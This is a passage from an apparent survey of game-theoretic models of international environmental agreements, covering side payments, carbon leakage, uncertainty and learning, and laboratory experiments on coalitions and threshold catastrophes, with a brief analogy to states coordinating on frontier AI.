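Such payments depend on everyone knowing what each state would get by leaving. Under the sharing rule, a state that seems to care less about the problem receives more, so governments have a reason to understate how much they would benefit. A government that does this convincingly may receive payments instead of making them.

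States might also accept payments and then cheat. Petrakis and Xepapadeas designed a safeguard for cases where the donors can measure total pollution but not each country's emissions. If total pollution exceeds the agreed level, the donors hold back an amount equal to the smallest payment. There is then too little to pay every recipient in full, and a country that might go short can require others to prove what they emitted. Any country found to have cheated gets nothing. The safeguard doesn't protect recipients from donors that stop paying, because Petrakis and Xepapadeas assume that the donors are committed.

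### When a few states hold most of the capability

In the examples with large and small states, the states able to do most of the abatement also receive most of its benefits. But a few states can have most of the ability to abate even when the benefits are spread evenly. Suppose ten states benefit equally, but the marginal cost of abatement rises only a tenth as fast in two of them as in the other eight.

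If the two more capable states formed a coalition, one of the other eight would want to join, because it would have to do little and its membership would lead the pair to abate much more. But each of the pair would then do better by leaving. Without payments, the only stable coalitions consist of two or three of the less capable states, and even three achieve only 4% of the gains from cooperation. This is worse than the 12% that three of ten identical states achieve, because the states that could do most stay out.

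With payments, the less capable state can join the pair and give each member 9 units, just enough to keep both in. This coalition achieves 30% of the gains. It can't grow further, because Finus and McGinty showed that when benefits are equal, the limit is three members however much costs differ. States with equal benefits already abate up to the same marginal cost before they cooperate, so they gain less from shifting the work to wherever it is cheapest.

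When capability is concentrated, an effective agreement therefore needs fewer states, but those states still need a reason to join. They have one if they also bear most of the harm the agreement would prevent, or if the states that bear it can pay them. The same applies to frontier AI, however few states lead in it. The leaders' relative size also matters, because two states of similar size can cooperate without payments, while a state more than twice the size of any other has to pay others to join.

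## How non-members respond to restraint by members

In the standard example, outsiders abate the same amount whatever the coalition does. Real outsiders may do less when members do more, or they may do more as well. Either response changes how large a coalition can be and how much it achieves.

### Flat, falling and rising reactions

The slope of a state's reaction function is how much its best level of abatement changes when others abate more. This slope depends on *marginal damage*, the harm that one more unit of emissions does to the state, because avoiding that harm is what the state gains by abating one more unit.

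- If marginal damage is constant, as in the standard example, a unit of abatement is worth the same to a state whatever the others do, so its reaction function is flat.
- If marginal damage rises with emissions, the first units of pollution do little harm and later ones do more. When other states abate, a state gains less from its own abatement and does less of it, so its reaction function slopes down.
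- If marginal damage falls as emissions rise, the first units do most of the harm. One more unit hardly matters to a lake that is already dead, and cleaning it up may be worthwhile only if others clean up too. The reaction function then slopes up.

A small change to the standard example covers all three cases. Suppose another unit of abatement is worth b − gQ to each state instead of b, where Q is total abatement. A state then abates until c·qᵢ = b − gQ. If the others abate X units between them, its best choice is

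**qᵢ = (b − gX)/(c + g)**

For each extra unit that the others abate, the state abates g/(c + g) less. Marginal damage rises with emissions when g is positive, falls when g is negative, and is constant when g is zero, as in the standard example.

### How restraint leaks

Suppose three members each cut their emissions by 10 units, and seven outsiders each respond by emitting 1 more unit. The members cut 30 units in total, but global emissions fall by only 23, so leakage is 7/30, or 23%.

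In the equation above, leakage is 23% for this coalition when c is 23 times g. Leakage also depends on how many states stay outside. With the same c and g, three members among a hundred states would lose 81% of their effort to leakage, while nine members among ten would lose 4%. Leakage of this kind can't reach 100%, because outsiders do less only because total abatement has risen. If they cancelled the whole increase, they would have no reason to do less.

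These outsiders respond because they have a weaker incentive to abate. Leakage can also come through markets, even where marginal damage is constant. When members burn less fuel, its world price falls and outsiders burn more. Members' restraint also raises their firms' costs, so production may move abroad, as AI development might if only some countries restrained it. Böhringer and Rosendahl show in *Understanding Carbon Leakage* that these two channels reinforce each other. They also find that leakage through the fuel market is smaller when fuel supply responds strongly to price, because producers then extract less instead of selling the same amount at a lower price.

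Leakage can also be negative. If members' policies lead firms to develop cleaner technology, outsiders may adopt it and emit less.

### Why the slope changes the stable size

In the standard example, a member that leaves a coalition of three saves 4 units of cost and loses 4 units of benefit, so it is indifferent. If all states choose their abatement at the same time, any downward slope in marginal benefit makes it leave. With ten states and c equal to 23 times g, it saves 1.35 units of cost by leaving and loses 0.97 units of benefit. Both amounts are smaller than in the standard example because all states abate less. The loss shrinks more because outsiders now make up for part of the lost abatement.

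Even a coalition of two is narrowly unstable in this example, because a member that leaves saves 0.621 and loses 0.620. It would be stable if the slope were slightly gentler. Finus and colleagues proved more generally that, with quadratic costs and benefits, no coalition of more than two is stable when reactions slope down and all states move at the same time.

An upward slope has the opposite effect. Outsiders also reduce their restraint when a member leaves, so the member loses more by leaving. The third member, otherwise indifferent, now strictly prefers to stay.

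### Who moves first

Moving first helps a coalition only if outsiders respond to what it does. If outsiders abate the same amount whatever the coalition does, its members have no response to take into account, so they choose the same abatement whether they move before the outsiders or at the same time.

If non-members abate less when members abate more, members that move first take this leakage into account. With leakage of 23%, a unit abated by one member raises total abatement by only 0.77 units. Three members therefore weigh the cost of a unit against 2.3 times its value to one state, instead of three times. The table shows the effect on a coalition of three among ten states, with abatement in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c.

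| | All choose at once | Members choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Each member abates | 1.77 | 1.43 |
| Each outsider abates | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Total abatement | 9.44 | 8.66 |
| Each member gets | 5.935 | 6.005 |
| A member that left would get | 6.318 | 5.998 |

For a given coalition, moving first reduces total abatement. But it also shifts some of the burden to outsiders, which makes leaving just unattractive enough for the coalition of three to be stable. Without it, the ten states would abate only 6.97 units. The coalition achieves about a quarter of the gains from cooperation, so moving first helps in this example.

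A treaty helps much less when non-members offset a large share of members' abatement, although coalitions are then larger. Diamantoudi and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Members abate more because they count the benefit to one another, but less because they know non-members will offset part of what they do. At a critical coalition size the two effects cancel, and members abate exactly as much as they would without a treaty. In a smaller coalition, they abate less than they would without one.

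With quadratic costs and benefits, this critical size is (c + ng)/(c + g). The next table compares it with results from simulations by Finus and colleagues of a hundred countries, in which members move first. The last two columns give the increase in total welfare over having no agreement.

| Share of others' extra abatement that one outsider offsets | Critical size | Stable coalition | Gain from full cooperation | Gain from the stable coalition |
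|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 1.2 | 3 | 136% | 1.9% |
| 1.6% | 2.6 | 3 | 13% | 0.09% |
| 7.4% | 8.3 | 9 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 44% | 45 | 46 | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 99% | 99.4 | 100 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

The large coalitions are at most one member above the critical size, so their members do little more than they would have done alone. This is why Barrett's large first-mover coalitions achieved so little.

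It is also unclear whether a treaty lets its members move first. To do so, they must commit to a level of abatement that outsiders treat as fixed, even though the members would prefer to abate more once outsiders have responded. If members can revise their targets as easily as outsiders can, the simultaneous model fits better.

Without a treaty, a country can also exploit the tendency of others to emit less when it emits more. Harstad points out that greenhouse gases accumulate, so a country that emits more today gives others a reason to emit less later. It may also invest less in green technology, because others will then expect it to emit more and will cut their own emissions. The outcome without cooperation can therefore be worse for the world than one-period models suggest, which makes the gains from cooperation larger.

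### When adaptation makes others follow

States can also protect themselves against climate change through *adaptation*, such as building sea walls, which benefits only the state that pays for it. *Climate agreements in a mitigation-adaptation game* (Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques, 2018) showed that adaptation can enlarge a coalition, even though a well-protected state has less reason to cut emissions. It can do this by making reaction functions slope up, so that each state cuts its emissions more when others cut theirs more.

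Suppose other states abate one more unit, which directly lowers the value of a state's own next unit of abatement by 2. The state now expects less climate change, so it reduces its adaptation by 0.8 units. Each unit of adaptation it gives up raises the value of its next unit of abatement by 4, for an indirect effect of 3.2. That unit is therefore worth 1.2 more overall, so the state abates more. If the indirect effect had been smaller than 2, its reaction function would still have sloped down.

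In the quadratic model with seven or more states, a coalition of three remains stable when states respond to more abatement by others by abating more themselves. The grand coalition is also stable if this response is strong enough, but only within a narrow range. With ten states that all move at once, a stable grand coalition requires the marginal benefit of abatement to rise with total abatement at least 0.95% as fast as marginal cost rises with a state's own abatement. At 1%, the ten states' joint payoff would have no maximum, and the model no longer applies.

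This helps explain the simulations in an earlier version of the paper, *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game* (2016). In one set of 2,620 cases with ten countries, adaptation made every reaction function slope up, yet the stable coalition had three members in 2,616 cases and all ten in the other four. In *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game*, Borrero and Rubio (2021) likewise found that the grand coalition could be stable only if adaptation was extremely effective. Otherwise, an agreement had at most three or six members, depending on its type.

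Even when every state joins, there may be little to gain. In one case that Finus and colleagues simulated, all hundred countries cooperate, which raises their welfare by only 0.01%. Adaptation makes each country's abatement rise steeply with that of the others, but it also removes almost all of the reason for a treaty. The first unit of abatement would be worth 10 to a country that could not adapt, and the simulation's parameters imply that it is worth only 0.0016 to a country that can.

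In the same case, only three countries cooperate if members move first. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024), in *The Stackelberg vs. Nash-Cournot Folk-theorem in International Environmental Agreements*, note that studies commonly report larger coalitions when members move first, but with upward slopes moving first can shrink them. Members that move first abate more because they know outsiders will follow. All states benefit, but outsiders benefit more because they bear less of the extra cost, so leaving becomes more attractive.

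Finus and colleagues found one exception to Barrett's paradox, in which adaptation makes abatement more valuable instead of less. They found only one study that claimed this effect, on flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers, so there is little evidence for it.

Some studies find that countries' environmental standards rise together, and attribute this mainly to political pressure, trade and the spread of cleaner technology. These findings make upward-sloping reactions plausible for some environmental problems, although not all of the studies concern climate change and none covers adaptation.

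### How much carbon leaks

Estimates of carbon leakage vary widely. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed studies of markets in which firms trade a limited number of emission permits. In 25 modelling studies, estimated leakage ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Estimates were about 9 percentage points lower where the policy included measures against leakage, such as carbon border taxes.

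Estimated leakage also fell as the coalition grew, by about 5 percentage points for each additional 10% of the world's emissions that a policy covered. Leakage depends on which states join, too. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through trade in goods falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's efforts. A coalition therefore achieves more per unit of effort as it grows, which gives members a reason to recruit large exporters in particular.

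Studies of what actually happened find less leakage through trade. Chen and colleagues pooled three such studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods, but they did find a significant shift of investment towards places without emissions trading. Some US power companies under regional schemes replaced their own output with electricity from plants outside those schemes.

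This evidence gives less reason for optimism than it seems to. Most of the trade studies cover early phases of the European market, when firms in vulnerable industries received many free permits. Trade studies also can't measure leakage across the whole economy, including the effect of cheaper fuel on consumption elsewhere.

An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage in manufacturing from data on 49 countries and 14 sectors between 2000 and 2020. The average, 14%, was well above the median of about 3% because leakage was much higher in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. Carbon taxes and emissions trading increased both the volume of imports and the carbon emitted per unit of imports. Support for clean technology tended to make imports less carbon-intensive, so the choice of policy affects how much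 of a country's emissions cuts outsiders offset.

On most of these estimates, leakage offsets less than half of members' restraint. Leakage can have a larger effect on membership. If it worked through weaker incentives in the ten-state model with simultaneous choices, leakage of 3% would be enough to make one member leave a coalition of three, and at 27% not even a pair would be stable.

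## Uncertainty and learning before and after signing

The models so far mostly assume that each state knows what it would gain from a treaty, but governments often don't know. When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, he cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". Kolstad (2003) points out in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that the European Union acknowledged the same uncertainties and concluded that waiting was dangerous.

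Uncertainty might help states agree. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1985 that people who don't know how a rule will affect them tend to choose one they could accept from any position. They called this the *veil of uncertainty*, and the political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to environmental treaties. Richard Cooper, however, concluded from the history of treaties against communicable diseases that countries rarely cooperate until they know what cooperation will achieve. The two views are compatible because Young was writing about uncertainty over who would gain, while Cooper meant uncertainty over whether cooperation would produce any gains at all.

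### Three states behind the veil

*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) models the veil of uncertainty with three states. The states have equal costs but will benefit differently from abatement, and they negotiate either before or after they learn who will benefit most. Suppose that, in the standard example, c is 1 and each unit of abatement will turn out to be worth 1 to one state, 2 to another and 3 to the last.

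Before the states learn which is which, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit, so the three are effectively identical. A coalition of all three is stable, and each member abates 6 units and expects a payoff of 18. A state that refused to join would also expect 18, so the coalition's stability again depends on the assumption that indifferent states join.

The table shows their payoffs once they know their benefits.

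| Benefit per unit | All three cooperate | This state leaves, the others cooperate | All act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

The state that benefits least now leaves. The other two can't sustain a coalition either, because the middle state would get 9.5 in it and 10 if all three states acted alone. The three states' total payoff falls from 54 to 29.

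Other numbers give similar results. With equal costs, a member of a coalition of three stays only if its benefit is at least the average of the other two's, so all three stay only if their benefits are equal. Two states can cooperate if the larger benefit is no more than about 1.41 times the smaller. After learning, the model therefore gives a coalition of two or none. Na and Shin concluded that better scientific information may make the world worse off.

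### Before joining, after joining or never

Later papers distinguish three cases, according to what states know when they make each decision.

| | When they decide whether to join | When they choose their abatement |
|---|---|---|
| Full learning | Known | Known |
| Partial learning | Unknown | Known |
| No learning | Unknown | Unknown |

The Kyoto Protocol came closest to partial learning. States adopted it in 1997 but did not have to meet their targets until 2008–12, and climate science advanced in between.

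Partial learning makes the coalition of three more secure in the example. If one state refuses to join, the other two choose their abatement after they learn their benefits. The state that refuses then expects 17 (the average of 10.5, 18 and 22.5), less than the 18 it expects from joining.

*The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo 2009, published in 2013) extended the model to any number of states. It also separated uncertainty about the level of benefits, which is the same for all states, from uncertainty about how benefits are distributed. Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* added uncertainty about the distribution of costs. With partial learning or none, the stable coalition always has three members. The table gives their other results for ten states.

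| What is uncertain | Payments between members | Stable coalition with full learning | Total welfare, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of benefits | Make no difference | 3 | Full and partial equal, then none |
| Distribution of benefits | No | 2 | None, partial, full |
| Distribution of benefits | Yes | More than 3 on average | Full, none, partial |
| Level and distribution of benefits | No | Fewer than 3 on average | Partial, none, full |
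| Level and distribution of benefits | Yes | More than 3 on average | Full, partial, none |
| Distribution of costs | No | 2 | Partial, full, none |
| Distribution of costs | Yes | 3 | Full and partial equal, then none |

Learning the level of benefits, b, helps states in the standard example. The stable coalition has three members however large b is, so the information can't break it up, and states can abate more when abatement is worth more. If b is equally likely to be 1 or 3 for everyone, three cooperating states get an average of 22.5 each when they know its value and 18 when they don't.

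Learning only which states benefit most doesn't help a coalition of all states, because its abatement depends on the sum of the benefits, which it already knows. When states act separately, this information does harm. In Na and Shin's model, three states acting alone without it abate 2 units each, at a combined cost of 6. If they know their individual benefits, they abate 1, 2 and 3 units. Total abatement is the same but costs 7, because the state that benefits most spends more on its extra unit than the state that benefits least saves by abating one unit less.

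Learning therefore does the most harm when only the distribution of benefits is uncertain. Finus and Pintassilgo consider this unlikely for climate change, where the level of benefits is also uncertain. When both are uncertain and there are no payments between states, full learning gives the worst outcome of the three learning scenarios for ten states but the best for 32 or more.

### More members when they matter least

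Kolstad and Ulph (2008) found that learning could do harm even when only the common level of benefits was uncertain. They used the yes-or-no model, in which the stable coalition is just large enough to make restraint worthwhile for its members.

Suppose there are 20 states, restraint costs a state 1, and one state's restraint is equally likely to be worth 0.09 or 0.26 to every state.

| | Stable coalition | Expected total gain |
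|---|---|---|
| Full learning | 12 if the benefit is low, 4 if it is high | 13.2 |
| Partial learning | 4, which act only if the benefit is high | 8.4 |
| No learning | 6 | 15 |

Full learning raises average membership from six to eight but lowers the expected gain, because the larger coalition forms when restraint is worth less, as in Barrett's inverse relation. Partial learning does worst because membership stops at four. Four members are enough to act if the benefit proves high, so a fifth state would give up 1 to gain 0.26 and stays out. If the benefit proves low, four members are too few to act.

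Kolstad's 2003 draft showed that partial learning can also support a larger coalition. If the chance of a low benefit in this example were above about 90%, the coalition of four would still be stable, but so would a coalition of 12, because one member's departure would probably cause the other 11 to stop restraining themselves.

*Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus, 2018) simulated 500,000 cases of this model. Full learning gave the highest expected membership in 88% of cases but the highest expected welfare in only 11%, while no learning gave the highest welfare in 87%. *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2011) extended the model to risks that differ between countries and also reached a mostly negative conclusion about learning.

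Finus and Pintassilgo attribute their disagreement with Kolstad and Ulph to differences in the models' equations. When states can only choose whether to abate, they can't use better information to adjust how much. The information mainly affects how many states join, and more join when abatement matters less.

### When the veil stops helping

Kolstad and Ulph assumed that states care only about their average payoff. Ulph and colleagues repeated the simulations with risk-averse states, using a standard measure of risk aversion that is zero for a state indifferent to risk. At about 1, a state values 100 for certain and an even chance of 50 or 200 equally, although the gamble is worth 125 on average.

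| Risk aversion | No learning is best | Full learning is best | Partial learning is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 47% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 17% | 81% | 2% |
| 10 | 4% | 92% | 4% |

Cautious states give more weight to the possibility that damage will be high. Without learning, restraint therefore becomes worthwhile for a smaller group, and the stable coalition shrinks. In the 20-state example, it would shrink from six states towards four.

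Ulph and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may explain why it took so long to get from Kyoto to a more substantial agreement in Paris. But their model has only one period, so waiting for information has no downside. Because real states go on emitting while they wait, full learning would work less well in practice than it does in the simulations.

Payments can also remove the advantage of ignorance. In Na and Shin's model with benefits of 1, 2 and 3, the three states get 54 in total if they cooperate, and need 10.5, 18 and 22.5 respectively, or 51 in total, to stay. The state that benefits most can pay the one that benefits least 10.5 and still prefer to stay. Under partial learning, each state averages over the positions it might end up in, so it compares 18 with 17, which are the same totals divided by three. Payments have much the same effect as this averaging once the positions are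 known.

Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended Na and Shin's model to more countries and found that the timing of learning hardly matters if countries can pay one another. With four or more countries, the grand coalition fails the usual stability test even before they learn anything, as in the standard example. Under the gamma-core's assumption that the remaining countries act individually once any leave, payments can hold the grand coalition together even after learning.

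Finus and Pintassilgo found that payments could even make full learning the best case. When states differ, a coalition lowers its abatement costs by dividing the work efficiently among its members, and outsiders don't share in that saving. In *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2012) likewise reached much more positive conclusions about learning, using a climate model in which regions differ and can pay one another.

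Signing before states know their own benefits also helps only if they cannot easily leave once they find out. In Na and Shin's example, the state that learns its benefit is only 1 gets nothing as a member and would get 10.5 by leaving. Under the Paris Agreement, it could leave with a year's notice. Ulph's *International environmental agreements, uncertainty and learning* compared members that commit permanently with members that decide again each period. In an earlier version of the model, where average damage did not depend on accumulated pollution, future learning could not affect how many states joined at first if they were free to reconsider.

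Some states also know more than others about how a treaty would affect them, although these models assume that all states begin with the same expectations. A country that depends on oil exports, for example, already has a fair idea of how a climate treaty would affect it.

### Doubt about where catastrophe begins

Knowing what states are uncertain about is even more important when they face a possible catastrophe. In Barrett's example, 20 states know that they must together abate 600 units to avoid one. A state abates its share of 30 if it would lose 500 in the catastrophe, because reducing its abatement to 1 unit would gain it only 420.5.

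Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be needn't change this. If the loss is equally likely to be 300 or 700, a state still expects to lose 500 by cutting back.

Doubt about the threshold, by contrast, can give each state a reason to cut back. Suppose the loss from catastrophe is 500 but the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 400 to 800 units. To rule out catastrophe, each state must abate 40 units. If one state cuts back to 1 unit, total abatement falls only to 761, and the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to just under 10%. That state saves about 800 in costs and loses about 88, of which 49 is its expected loss from catastrophe and 39 is ordinary benefit. Any state would therefore cut back.

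When states know the threshold, the last unit of abatement prevents the whole catastrophe, but when they are uncertain about it, each unit only makes catastrophe slightly less likely, and most of that benefit goes to other states. States then have the same incentives as in the standard example, in which a coalition of three forms. Total abatement is only 26 units, so the catastrophe is certain. To coordinate on avoiding all risk, the states in this example would have to know the threshold to within about 1.4% either way.

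*International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty* (Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel, 2014) found that participation may rise, even to full cooperation, when pollution makes a sudden increase in damage more likely. But in Murphy's 2010 master's essay, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements with Endogenous Uncertainty*, uncertainty that grows with emissions can only reduce participation. The effect on participation may therefore depend on how the risk changes with emissions.

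In Barrett's model, learning more before acting could help or harm the 20 states. If they knew the threshold was 600 but not whether the loss would be 300 or 700, they would prevent the catastrophe. If they learned that the loss would be 300, each would gain by doing less to prevent the catastrophe, and it would happen. If they instead knew the loss would be 500 and learned where the threshold lay between 400 and 800, they could coordinate to prevent the catastrophe whenever the threshold was below about 652. That is 63% of cases, compared with none if they did not learn the threshold.

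## Laboratory experiments on coalitions and shared catastrophe

Nobody can directly observe what a government expects to gain from a treaty, so when few states join, it is hard to tell whether the others are free riding or have little to gain. In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs, pay students according to the rules of a model, and count how many join. The closest test of the standard example produced coalitions of about the predicted size. In other experiments, players often turned down profitable coalitions because someone else would have gained more.

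### Three members out of ten

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, ran the standard example with students in Magdeburg. Each group of ten stayed together for ten rounds, and one round, drawn at random, determined their pay. A student outside a coalition earned most by contributing 5 tokens. Each member of a coalition of k students had to contribute 5k tokens, the amount that was best for the coalition. The whole group would have earned most if everyone had contributed 50 tokens.

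Dannenberg and colleagues also tested less demanding terms. In one version, members had to contribute only half of what was best for the coalition, which should make a coalition of six stable. In another, each member proposed a minimum contribution after learning how many had joined, and every member had to contribute at least the lowest amount proposed. Each version had ten groups. The predicted contributions in the table follow from the predicted coalition sizes.

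| Rule | Predicted members | Average members | Predicted contribution per player | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition possible | – | – | 5 | 12.3 |
| Members contribute what is best for the coalition | 3 | 3.50 | 8 | 12.1 |
| Members contribute half of that | 6 | 3.22 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Members set their own minimum | 3 | 5.07 | 8 | 14.8 |
| All ten must take part in setting a minimum | 10 | 10 | 50 | 22.1 |

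In the second row, the average coalition had three or four members, and contributions were no higher than without one, which seems to support the pessimists. That comparison slightly understates the effect of coalitions, because contributions without one started high and fell over the rounds. In the last five rounds, groups that could form a coalition contributed more than groups that could not.

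The third row makes the success less convincing. Halving the members' obligations should have doubled the coalition, but about a third of the students joined in both versions. In the model, a state's decision depends entirely on how many others join, but the size of the previous coalition made no significant difference to the students' decisions. Whether a student had joined in the previous round strongly predicted whether they would join again. The coalition may therefore have been close to three partly because about a third of the students were willing to join anyway.

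Coalitions attracted more members when members could set their own minimum contribution. In the model, the stable size is still three if players always propose what is best for the coalition, but other proposals can support a coalition of any size. In the experiment, larger coalitions chose lower minimums, close to the levels at which coalitions of their size would be stable in the model. On average, members contributed 83% of what was best for the coalition.

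The version published in 2014, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, concludes that the results confirm the pessimistic theory, because voluntary coalitions of students achieved less than a minimum that everyone had to help set. How members vote on their commitments seems to matter less. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) found no significant difference in welfare between unanimity, qualified majority and simple majority.

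### Whether larger gains shrink coalitions

In Barrett's yes-or-no model, the stable coalition shrinks as restraint becomes more valuable. Nicholas Burger and Charles Kolstad tested this in 2009 with players who each contributed everything or nothing, but found that coalitions grew when contributions were worth more.

*Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods* (Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay, 2025) reports the same pattern among 108 participants in Virginia, who played in groups of six. Every player received a return of either 0.3 or 0.7 times each contribution. The yes-or-no model predicts a coalition of four at the lower return and two at the higher.

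However, this experiment differs from Barrett's game. To make players care about others to a known degree, Ball and colleagues based each player's pay partly on the earnings of the group's worst-off player. A player whose own earnings had a weight of one half in their pay lost money by contributing when the return was 0.3 but made money when it was 0.7, whatever the others did. The higher return therefore removed some players' reason to free ride, which never happens in the yes-or-no model.

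*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) provides a cleaner comparison, although this was not its main question. Students in Amsterdam played twenty rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points and said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The organisation cost 2 points to run and formed only if everyone willing to join then voted for it. Outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

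Each point a player contributed gave every player 0.4 points in one version of the experiment and 0.65 in the other. The smallest organisation that benefited its members had three members at the lower return and two at the higher. Larger organisations could also be equilibria, but Kosfeld and colleagues showed that the smallest was the only size at which every player would strictly lose by changing their choice.

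| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted members | 3 | 2 |
| Rounds in which an organisation formed | 43% | 60% |
| Average members when one formed | 3.82 | 3.49 |
| Organisations that included all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Average members over all rounds | 1.65 | 2.10 |

Organisations formed more often at the higher return. Those that formed were slightly smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant. If a round without an organisation counts as zero members, average membership rose with the return instead of falling from three to two. These experiments therefore give little support to the yes-or-no model's prediction that people cooperate in smaller groups when they have more to gain.

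### Refusing to carry a free rider

Most of the organisations in Amsterdam included everyone because players rejected the smaller ones. At the lower return, three members would have earned 23.3 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, while the fourth player would have earned 44 outside the organisation. Players went ahead with an organisation only 23% of the time when exactly three were willing to join, compared with 69% when all four were willing, and 94% in the last five rounds.

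This made free riding less profitable, on average, than joining. Suppose three players are willing to join and nobody contributes if the organisation fails. At those rates, the fourth could expect about 25.5 points from staying out and 28 from joining. At the higher return, the figures are about 34 and 49. The threat of collapse, which theorists have trouble making credible, was fairly credible here because the other three often gave up their own gains rather than let one player free ride.

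Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal payoffs. Patience might also explain it, since the same four people met again in the next round. Refusing an organisation of three might bring in the fourth player later, much as states in Kováč and Schmidt's model wait for a larger agreement.

An experiment on minimum participation clauses helps separate the two explanations. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) had groups of six vote in each round on how many members a coalition needed to take effect. Players then decided whether to join. They could see how many others had already joined, so they knew when their own decision was pivotal. Joining an effective coalition cost a player 10, and each contribution was worth 4.5 to every player.

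In half the groups, all six contributions counted, so everyone did best when all players joined. In the other half, only the first three counted, so any further contribution was wasted. The table gives the payoffs when all players have the same benefits.

| Outcome | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 10 | 60 |
| Three join | 13.5 | 23.5 | 111 |
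| Six join, all contributions count | 27 | – | 162 |
| Six join, only three contributions count | 13.5 | – | 81 |

When all contributions counted, 61% of votes were for a minimum of six. Players adopted that minimum in 72% of rounds, and the coalition formed most of the time. These results are good evidence that people understand a clause that sets a minimum and will use it.

When only three contributions counted, a minimum of three members was better for the group. A player with an even chance of being a member would expect to earn 18.5 from a coalition of three but only 13.5 from a coalition of six. Yet 27% of votes were for a minimum of six, which would prevent free riding but waste three contributions. Groups formed a coalition of six in 18% of rounds and a coalition of three in only 23%. When groups adopted a minimum of three, a coalition of that size formed only about half the time.

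The votes for six are easier to explain by a dislike of inequality than by patience, because the larger coalition paid its members no more than the smaller one. The later version, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, likewise reports that players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions that left room for free riders. The evidence comes from only twelve groups, three for each version of the payoffs, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the contrast between the two halves.

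The main objection to minimum participation clauses is that states can rewrite them after somebody refuses to join. These results don't answer that objection, because players could not lower the minimum after each round's vote. If five of the six had joined and then been free to sign without the last player, the clause might have worked much less well.

*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* surveys many experiments and finds similarly mixed results. Groups that choose their own rules tend to cooperate more than groups that have rules imposed on them. But many players fail to adopt a useful rule, particularly when it is expensive, allows free riding or gives them little chance to learn, and their groups often do badly.

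### Six players and a common target

Experiments on shared catastrophe usually leave out the decision to join a coalition and test whether a group can reach a target. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2008. Six students each received €40 and contributed €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If not, they risked losing all of it. The fair share was €20 each, or half their starting money.

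| Risk of losing everything if the group fails | Average payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if everyone contributes €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Only the first row clearly shows a failure to cooperate. At a risk of 90%, everyone would have earned far more by reaching the target, but half the groups still failed. At 50%, the players had no financial reason to prefer either course, and at 10% they were better off not contributing.

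The game at 90% resembles the threshold problems described earlier, in which reaching the target and giving up are both equilibria. Players also have a reason to hold out. If one player contributes nothing, the other five can still reach the target by giving €24 each. They would each keep €16, much better than the average of €4 they would keep if everyone gave up, while the player who gave nothing would keep €40. Each player can therefore hope that the others will make up the difference, but if several hold out, the group falls short.

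Inequality makes cooperation harder because players must also agree on who should pay more. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues gave players unequal amounts of money and set a 50% risk of catastrophe if a group missed its target. Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, while communication made them much more likely to. Successful groups tended to even out their wealth during the game, with richer players paying more.

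Richer players don't always do this. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the game with a 90% risk and, in some groups, starting amounts from €20 to €60. It found that poorer players carried a disproportionate share of the effort.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* suggests why communication helps. Players who could tell one another how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go did better, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind, which is when believing that the others have given up does the most damage. They had no effect on committed free riders.

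### How precisely players must know the threshold

In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether a known threshold for catastrophe turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, as Barrett's theory predicts. Players who knew where the threshold lay almost always avoided the catastrophe, even when they were uncertain how much they would lose. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the threshold lay.

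*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that other experiments have found similar results. Players who face an uncertain threshold still contribute more than players who face none, but rarely enough to keep the group safe.

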